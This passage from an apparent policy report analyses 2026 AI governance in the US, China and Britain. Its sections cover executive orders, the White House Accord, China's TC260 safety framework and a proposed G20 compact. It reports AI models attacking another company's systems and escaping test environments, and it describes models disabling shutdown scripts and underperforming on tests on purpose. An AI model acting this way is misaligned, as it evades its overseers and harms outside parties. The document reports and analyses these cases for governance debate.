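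There is a good case for this design. The evidence of danger is strongest for cyberattacks, the NSA has the expertise to measure that danger, and publishing the test would help attackers and let companies train models to do well on it. Voluntary access also has a chance of working when the companies want it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

The secrecy has drawbacks, though. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the order sets no defined standard for designating a model and no deadlines for the government's replies, and that developers have little ability to challenge a decision. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but on the day they briefed companies, the White House would not comment on whether the framework would be published, according to Semafor. A company that was not briefed would have had to decide whether to join without seeing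 the framework.

The framework also deals with models shortly before release, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. A government tester who arrives 30 days before release may find out what a model can do, but cannot catch an attack it made on another company two months earlier. Amodei's November proposals would have the law cover internal use as well as release.

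The order was also a partial return to Biden's policy. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed it but said the administration was redoing "something it hastily dismantled" in its first year, PBS reported. But Biden had required companies to share test results, whereas Trump asks them for access to the models themselves, which is more useful than a company's summary if they grant it.

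Some officials were still warning against too much regulation. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had written a week earlier that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN.

That summer the government went beyond voluntary arrangements and held up foreign nationals' access to Mythos and to Fable 5, another Anthropic model, for several weeks. This is hard to reconcile with a policy against permits, since a company that needs official agreement to offer a model to foreign customers needs something very like a permit. The hold restricted who could use the models, which is consistent with a fear of powerful tools reaching the wrong people but would do little about a model that its own maker could not control.

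### The government as a customer

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) three days after the order. The memorandum covers AI in the military and the intelligence agencies, and replaces one Biden issued in October 2024. Its main purpose is to speed up adoption, so Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers.

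It also contains the strongest federal language about control. All AI these agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. Agencies must prioritize research on these properties, and had until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security systems.

Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. One policy is that no company may be able to switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves. Commanders have an obvious reason to want this, but it also means that a company that discovers a dangerous fault in its model after delivery must get permission before fixing it, and the faulty model stays in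 use if approval is slow.

Trump's memorandum covers military escalation less fully than the Biden policy it replaced. Biden's guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to take humans out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Trump revoked that guidance along with Biden's memorandum, and the public text of his replacement does not mention nuclear weapons, though its classified annex may. The Pentagon had until early September to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and Trump asked for systems that respect the chain of command.

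Neither of the June documents provides new money. In the order, Trump told budget officials to look for existing grants that could pay for finding software flaws. The memorandum's plans for computing centres and research depend on what Congress appropriates.

In the US, the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* treated June as a turning point, as did Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) in China, and the two titles describe the change in almost the same way. The US government could make this change without agreeing with scientists about loss of control, because most of the new measures treat AI as a weapon that others might use.

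### The White House Accord

The summer's incidents and the companies' own calls for a slower pace put more pressure on the White House. On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what they called a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, better known as the White House Accord. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The companies made four commitments, which iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists:

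- to put in place robust internal controls that monitor what their AI can do;
- to set up internal teams for the purpose;
- to work with independent outside auditors;
- to form an independent committee that oversees the teams carrying out the controls.

The controls also have to monitor alignment, meaning whether a model does what its makers intend, and keep models from hacking into systems. So the accord deals with loss of control, which the June order does not. But it carries no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although the accord relies on outside auditors.

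The accord resembles the way publicly traded American companies handle their accounts. Managers maintain internal controls, an outside auditor checks the books, and a committee of independent directors supervises the auditor. These companies also all follow the same accounting rules, a public board inspects their auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord has the same structure but lacks these last three safeguards. AI safety auditors today have no agreed rules to audit against, and the company paying for the audit can choose a more lenient firm.

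The accord still has some value. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. A public promise can also have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive customers. If a company advertised that it complied with the accord but had no auditor, the FTC might have a case.

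### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. He named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The other members are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*.

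Clayton had already rejected a pause, saying on 30 September that it would be unwise for the United States to back away while other countries built the technology, and that consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He compared AI with aviation, saying the country had promoted the industry and safety at the same time.

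The comparison is good, but it supports more regulation than Clayton wants. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the federal government promoted flying and also licensed pilots and certified aircraft. Passengers came to trust aeroplanes partly because somebody other than the manufacturer had checked them. Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorise similar licences for AI models.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force would commission a study of the risks from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The White House said the members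 did not discuss new laws or rules.

They did warn companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for AI laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways users get around a model's safeguards).

Such warnings depend on companies noticing what their models do and admitting it to officials who could embarrass or prosecute them. In aviation, pilots report near misses to a confidential system run by NASA and get some protection from penalties in return. The Force has so far publicised the threat but no such protection. A company with a minor incident, a large contract at stake and no legal duty to report might well keep quiet.

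Members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor, and the companies will announce a roadmap for technical controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes fuller wording in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), which describes these areas as "including cybersecurity and biosecurity". The controls are meant to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

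Companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, which is strange because an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what to check. The companies also set their own standards, so the six could adopt six different minimums, and the statement doesn't require them to publish any. Still, the dates make the accord easier to judge, because by February anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is.

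According to the same statement, the government assessed that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials are evidently examining particular capabilities as they appear, but the public cannot verify their conclusion.

### What a Democratic Congress could change

Congress has done little so far. Trump opposed federal legislation when the companies signed the accord, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House task force report, according to Duball. The text of one bill, S. 3952, on GovInfo includes a part on voluntary standards, evaluation tools and testbeds, which would give work like CAISI's a firmer basis. A proposal by Sanders and Casar would go much further and outlaw AI that humans could not control.

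Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but they cannot legislate alone, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster and Trump can veto whatever passes. Trump said in November that he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety. An early test will come on 12 February, when the Force's 120 days run out.

Without the president's signature, the new majorities can still summon company executives and the Force's members to testify under oath, and demand to see the framework under Executive Order 14409. They can also refuse to override state laws, which may be their strongest leverage, because the White House and much of the industry want one national rule instead of 50 and only Congress can securely provide one. A plausible deal would replace the state laws with federal duties at least as strict as New York's and California's. Democrats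 who think a ban is necessary would find that hard to accept, and so might Republicans who think any duty helps China.

### Do the acts match the words?

Trump used the word "hoax" about robots and AI taking over, and that is the danger on which his government requires the least of companies. It has done the most about cyberattacks, with a classified threshold, a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate the repair of software flaws, and an instruction to prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers. It has done the second most about biological threats. Officials want to screen DNA orders and test models for weapons knowledge, but the June order has no biological threshold like the one for cyber. A government can respond to both cyber and biological threats with the police, intelligence and export tools it already has.

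The US government leaves the risk of losing control of AI largely to the companies. NSPM-11 sets a rule for systems the government buys. For other systems, it relies on the accord's internal controls, which the companies design, and a reporting system that depends on their honesty. Officials could argue that a legal threshold would be guesswork because scientists have no reliable test for whether a highly autonomous model will stay under control. That is a fair objection to a licence based on such a test, but not to mandatory incident reporting, which requires only a deadline and a penalty, as California and New York have shown.

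The government's actions also match its statements on China and foreign interference. No federal measure slows the training of a model or gives an outside body any say over an American company. The government is divided over whether the danger is real enough to prepare for. Clayton's officials are preparing for models that enter systems in unexpected ways, although Trump dismissed the companies' warnings in September.

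## How does China's government treat the risk?

Chinese officials talk about losing control of AI more openly than Trump and his officials do. President Xi Jinping has raised it with Trump in person, and China's standards writers have described AI systems that copy themselves and compete with humans for power. But little of this is legally binding. China's compulsory rules govern whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public, and they deal mainly with what the chatbot may say. Observers therefore disagree about whether Beijing takes catastrophic risk seriously or talks about safety mostly to help its diplomacy while giving priority to the spread of AI in its policy.

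### What Chinese officials have said

In July 2023, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, said governments should regulate AI to "prevent this technology from becoming a runaway horse". That October, Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a list of principles that China wants other countries to adopt, including that AI should always remain under human control. Xi used the same phrase in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The wording was almost three years old, so it is poor evidence that the attack on Hugging Face that month changed his mind.

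Xi has also raised the subject at home. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and he asked for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. State media published a summary, but Xi was instructing Chinese officials, so his remarks are better evidence of his priorities than a speech at an international conference.

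On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded two days later, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. In English, this sounds close to Trump's "hoax". But Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* translates the same words as "threat narratives" and includes more of the question Guo was asked, which also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security. Guo may have been objecting at least as much to the idea that China is a threat as to the idea that AI is one.

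Bloomberg then asked him to elaborate and to say how China assessed the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons, according to Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026). Guo's answer on 15 September was much milder. He said AI was developing at "an incredible speed" and that it was important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes more of his statement from the ministry's website, and he does not mention biology there either.

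Guo neither accepted nor explicitly refused a slowdown in either answer. RBC-Ukraine's *Китай слідом за Трампом не підтримує сповільнення розвитку ШІ*, citing NBC News, reports that the ministry called AI's development an unstoppable trend and said countries should cooperate on the risks instead of holding the technology back. Xinhua's accounts of the two answers do not include that remark.

State newspapers were blunter about the reasons. China Daily called the American executives' proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and said that a safety framework without China was "not quite global", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". The newspapers had a point about Amodei's plan, because he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits first and also wanted to restrict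 China's access to chips. A Chinese official could agree with him about the danger and still see no reason to support that plan. The objection is weaker against *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories asked for an international effort.

Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. He said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which cites Xinhua. The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* quotes his opening speech to APEC the day before, but the quoted passages mention AI only as a field for partnership and a source of growth.

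China's deputy ambassador to the UN, Sun Lei, also urged governments in September to be cautious with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, The Straits Times reported.

### Three versions of a safety framework

Most of China's official thinking about catastrophic risk is in the AI Safety Governance Framework. It comes from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which sets cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). TC260 published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, and has released a new version every September since.

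The passages on loss of control have become more concrete with each version. In 2024 the committee wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. In 2025 it added that such an AI might first make a sudden and unexpected leap in intelligence, and it adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, an expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in the 2025 version about loss of control and abuse of open-source models, alongside the party's usual focus on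 controlling information.

By September 2026 the committee was describing unintended behaviour by AI models that had already happened. A box in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that some models reportedly disabled the script meant to shut them down, that others deliberately performed worse once they noticed a test, and that some broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. OpenAI's agents did the last of these in July, though the box names no company. The preface says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control.

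The committee also uses the term catastrophic risk, saying that China should "actively study" guidelines, agreed by consensus, for dealing with such risks from AI. It recognises the problem but commits officials only to studying guidelines that do not exist yet.

The closest equivalent to a special tier for the most advanced systems is a risk-grading method that TC260 introduced in 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Developers and regulators are to grade a system by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how many people use it, then match safeguards to the grade. The scale has five levels, and more detailed rules for each industry are to follow, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*. The method works well for a model that runs part of a power grid, but less well for a frontier model in a company's own laboratory, which has no public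 users or application yet. Such a model, the kind that attacked Hugging Face, would score high only on intelligence.

TC260 uses "safety" very broadly. It lists other countries' export controls on chips as a safety risk because they might cut China off from parts and software. OhmyNews also found threats to state ideology and limits on carbon emissions in the framework. It argued that Washington fears AI escaping from humans while Beijing fears it escaping from the order of state and society. That overstates the difference, since the committee discusses models that resist shutdown at some length and Washington's measures are mostly about misuse. But the list is so broad that it is hard to tell how much weight the committee gives any one item.

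### Which rules bind companies?

Xi's government can compel companies more easily than Trump's can, but its binding rules cover little of what TC260 worries about.

| Document | Issued by | Status | What it says about catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, August 2023 | CAC and six other departments | Binding | Safety assessment and filing before a public launch, mainly about content |
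| Cybersecurity incident reporting rules, November 2025 | CAC | Binding | Serious network incidents reported within hours |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry | Government policy | Developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
| National standard on agent safety | In preparation | Will be mandatory | Not yet settled |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | TC260 | Guidance | Loss of control, misuse and recursive self-improvement |
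| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Voluntary, from outside government | Limits on dangerous capabilities |

Pre-release filing is the strongest of these tools. Before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a company must assess the service's safety and file it with the CAC. Under TC260's 2024 technical requirements, the company must test the model with a bank of questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should not answer. Most of the 31 risks TC260 lists concern content, such as subversion, discrimination and infringement of others' rights. TC260 also advised companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

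The filing rules exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory could train a very dangerous model and test it internally without filing anything. Executive Order 14409 has a similar gap. China's system is still stronger at release, because companies must comply with it. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the rules, and many launched them after the rules took effect that August, The Standard reported.

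China requires network operators to report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. California allows 15 days for most AI incidents. The Chinese rule covers damage to networks, whatever the cause, so it would probably apply if a company's model broke into somebody's servers, but it would not apply if the model deceived its testers. The reports go to the Chinese authorities, so foreign governments would not necessarily hear about either incident.

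The agent policy of May 2026 addresses the problem more directly, listing "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the policy, developers should improve their ability to notice, interrupt and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over decisions. *The Standard* calls these provisions rules, but a policy document of this kind usually guides officials and leaves penalties to laws and standards. The mandatory standard now in preparation could supply those penalties. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

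Guidance also has force in China even when it is not compulsory. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview that regulators can assess companies against the framework, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The CAC guides the people who write the framework and also handles the filings, so a company that ignored the framework would risk displeasing the office that approves its products. But assessing companies requires testing, and Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

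Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI have written the most specific Chinese document on frontier AI risks. Their July 2025 framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, and sets two kinds of limit. A model that crosses a yellow line shows warning signs, so its developer should add safeguards before using it more widely. A model that crosses a red line is too dangerous to develop or deploy further until the developer has reduced the risk.

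The laboratory, whose framework is voluntary, published test results the same month. None of the models had crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. American companies were in much the same position in 2025.

### Who is in charge?

No single Chinese body is clearly responsible for judging whether a frontier model is too dangerous, though several have a reasonable claim to part of the subject. The CAC controls public launches. The industry ministry supervises the companies and has its own research academy, CAICT. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planner, promotes adoption. The science ministry handles research ethics, the public security ministry handles crime, and the state security ministry handles foreign threats. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad.

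The drafters of TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to using AI safely, include bodies attached to the health, education and emergency ministries, two of the country's largest banks, and companies such as Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Xiaomi. Involving so many kinds of organisation is a good way to get practical rules into hospitals and banks, but a poor way to decide quickly whether a laboratory should stop a training run.

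The founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched it in February 2025, at the time of the Paris summit, and present it as China's counterpart to Britain's AISI and similar institutes abroad. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, and its main role so far has been to represent China in international discussions. Its members can test models, but the association has no legal power to make companies hand them over.

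Xi could settle these questions by giving one ministry the job, and in an emergency he could order a laboratory to stop without consulting any ministry. But someone would first have to notice the danger and tell him, and an official whose ministry promotes AI might be slow to do that.

A general AI law could also assign the responsibility. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. The Straits Times reported that Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, so the work is still at an early stage.

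### Does Beijing take catastrophic risk seriously?

The evidence that China's government takes catastrophic AI risk seriously comes mainly from what officials tell each other in Chinese. In 2024, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 wrote about AI that competes with humans for control, two years before the heads of the big American companies asked for a slower pace. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), said on 1 September 2026 that China should be especially alert to frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a "security barrier" around AI, according to Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026).

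Some of China's most respected computer scientists are worried too. In April 2026, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a statement in London with Bengio and others, warning that groups with limited skills might gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). Yao and Zhang do not speak for the government, but Tsinghua is a state university and published the warning on its website.

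Chen's article is weaker evidence than it looks. He named two American systems, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Fear of a rival's models could just as easily justify building Chinese ones faster.

The evidence for the opposite view is mainly what the government promotes. In the 2026 framework, TC260 calls AI innovation and development the "first priority". In August 2025 the State Council told the whole economy to adopt AI, and set a target of more than 70% penetration by 2027 for devices and agents based on the new technology. The government is promoting agents this widely although its own experts say that they can slip out of control. CAICT admitted in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that the defences are still at an exploratory stage.

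The new framework's release date probably owes little to diplomacy, though sceptics can also point to the timing. TC260 had released the earlier versions in September too, on 9 September 2024 and 15 September 2025. It released this one on 14 September, the day Guo complained about fear-mongering and shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Guo did use the framework for diplomacy, citing it to reporters the next day as proof that China takes safety seriously. That suited a government that was also promoting its new World AI Cooperation Organization.

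Both cases can be largely right, because Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable. Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised". His organisation works to bring the two sides together, so he has some reason to stress agreement, but his description fits the documents. An official who thinks standards and supervision can contain AI can promote its rapid spread and warn about loss of control without seeing a conflict. The two conflict only if the technology improves faster than the standards, a possibility TC260 raises in its preface.

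Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, make this problem harder, and Chinese companies have made them a selling point. They also have benefits. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, to investigate the July attack after more restricted American models proved less useful. But TC260 notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. In August 2026 another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got out of a test environment at Britain's AISI. Xi could order Moonshot to stop work but could not recall a model that people abroad had already downloaded.

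The CAC has shown it will make companies wait, but in 2023 it did so under rules that are mainly about content. Holding back a model because of what it could do, or stopping a company from publishing a model's weights, would be much stronger evidence of concern about catastrophe than a fourth version of the framework.

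## Why is Britain asking for a global agreement on control of AI?

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree in November 2027 on rules that keep AI under human control. His government runs one of the best-regarded institutes for testing frontier models. But American and Chinese companies build most of those models, and no British regulator can stop the release of a model the institute finds dangerous. An international agreement would give Britain more influence over the technology than it has on its own.

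### An institute that relies on goodwill

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that they have found dozens of vulnerabilities this way and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget.

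In February 2025, the same week that Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, Keir Starmer's government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers told it to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to leave bias and free speech aside. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls this a sharp turn with "major global implications for AI safety". The turn was less sharp for catastrophic risk, because weapons and cyberattacks are two of the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and AISI kept working on the risk of losing control of AI.

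AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned in November 2026 that its early access to new models was under threat. That access also depends on the US government, which held up foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models for several weeks in the summer of 2026.

### The bill that Labour promised

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Neither Starmer's government nor Burnham's has introduced such a bill. On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, asked for something broader in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

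The committee found that British laws apply mainly once an AI system is in use, which leaves responsibility with users instead of designers. It noted that regulators have no power to test a system before release or block its release, and that AISI has no statutory power at all. The committee wants a law with heavier duties for riskier systems. A new statutory body would test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*.

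The committee also proposed prohibitions, with the details to come after a public consultation. These could cover the development of very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. But the committee was mostly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions, so its report is better evidence that MPs and peers want an AI law than that they fear a catastrophe.

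Even on those subjects, not everyone thinks Britain needs new laws. The data protection regulator told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Ludlam and colleagues, who advise businesses, doubt that one body could know enough about every industry.

The government's reply was due by 14 November. On 30 November, Burnham announced a cybersecurity bill but no AI bill. A backbencher's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill had reached Parliament by October, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, but such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

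### How Burnham came to the subject

Burnham took office on 20 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected him to struggle to balance his domestic priorities with a more dangerous international situation. A week into the job, he posted a video asking whether AI could build a train, and many people in the technology industry mocked it. The Greek site Enikos reports this in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), its summary of a Politico analysis based largely on anonymous sources. One government official had the impression that Burnham did not care about AI at all when he took office.

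By late September, Burnham was telling reporters that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its ties with the European Union, the United States and China. He said that warnings from knowledgeable people had made him think again, though he did not want to become a "doom-monger" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). His allies attribute the rethink to accumulating reports and several persuasive people, including Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, French President Emmanuel Macron and King Charles.

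The King has run something of a campaign of his own on AI. On 4 December he hosted executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Companies that back the principles accept a "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but the principles are not meant to shape regulation.

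Burnham's urgency seems to come from a cyberattack in late November that forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits, to take some services offline. According to Enikos, one of Politico's sources said the attack persuaded Burnham that matters were getting serious. Some officials thought instead that he needed a headline for his upcoming hearing before MPs.

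### What AISI told him, and what he told Parliament

The hearing took place on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the House of Commons committees. Burnham based his warning on a letter that AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had sent him the day before. They wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI, if it keeps developing as it is now, could improve more quickly than people's means of supervising it, and that the resulting harm might be significant. Burnham kept these hedges when he read the passage out, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) shows. The Associated Press changed "highly uncertain" to "not certain", which makes the directors sound surer than they were.

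De Zoete and Burnikell were comparing how fast AI is improving with how fast people are getting better at controlling it, and AISI has measured only the first. Its testers had found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Nobody has a comparable measure of progress in controlling AI, so the directors had good reason to say they were highly uncertain.

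They were firmer about the present, writing that nobody has found a way to guarantee that a model will always do what its makers want, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). They also thought that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", citing the companies' own figures. OpenAI had valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. The companies have some interest in reporting impressive numbers, and spending on agents does not show how much of the research the agents could do without people.

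Burnham had also asked for the letter. According to Enikos, he wanted AISI's strongest concerns in time for the hearing. AISI would naturally respond by writing more about dangers than about reasons for calm, so it would be a mistake to read the letter as balanced. AISI's directors did, however, express their uncertainty in its most important sentence.

Burnham went somewhat further than they had, telling the committee that the world was already "at the tipping point" and that AI could become a seriously harmful technology. He was more careful in the written version in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). There he said it looked as though the world could be approaching a moment when AI improves itself without human direction, in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling.

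He also told MPs that AI tools had enabled the attack on the pensions department, citing its speed and nature, though investigators had not yet established who was responsible. He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* noted that he did not break this figure down. It may partly reflect victims looking harder for signs of AI. If people used AI to attack the department, that was misuse, which would be a good reason to spend more on cyber defence but is not evidence that AI systems are escaping human control.

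Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It may help fill the gap left when the government abolished its technology ministry over the summer. The Budget had added £500 million, which has to cover frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It does not yet cover government departments, including the one whose troubles Burnham described, and ministers have promised only to review whether it should.

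### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when they meet in his home region on 27 and 28 November 2027. It would be based on four principles that he calls guardrails. According to Enikos, he and his team worked on them over the weekend before the hearing. So far they are closer to aims than rules.

Human control is the principle closest to AISI's warning. It holds that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. No developer could comply with the first part if it is read strictly, since AISI's directors wrote that nobody knows how to make a model behave consistently as intended. The second part is more practical. In its 2026 policy on agents, China already asks developers to detect and interrupt improper behaviour, and Trump's memorandum on military AI defines controllability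 in nearly the same way. If a compact were limited to monitoring and interruption, both governments would be agreeing to something they already want from their own suppliers.

Under the principle of transparency, developers would tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Governments would need to agree on how quickly and to whom. Reporting deadlines in New York and China differ widely, and neither place requires companies to tell other countries. Australia had an obvious interest in knowing that an OpenAI agent had opened its Medicare files. An international agreement would therefore add most by requiring reports to the affected government. Full publication could backfire, because details of a software flaw help attackers until somebody repairs it.

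The principle of independent checks would let outside experts verify that developers are managing the risks. Burnham has offered AISI's help to companies and to other countries. But "independent" could mean a government institute with employee-like access or an auditor whom the company chooses and pays, as in the White House Accord. AISI could test the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 without special permission, but testing an unreleased model in Shanghai or San Francisco requires the developer's consent. The Chinese and US governments would also worry about foreign inspectors taking secrets home.

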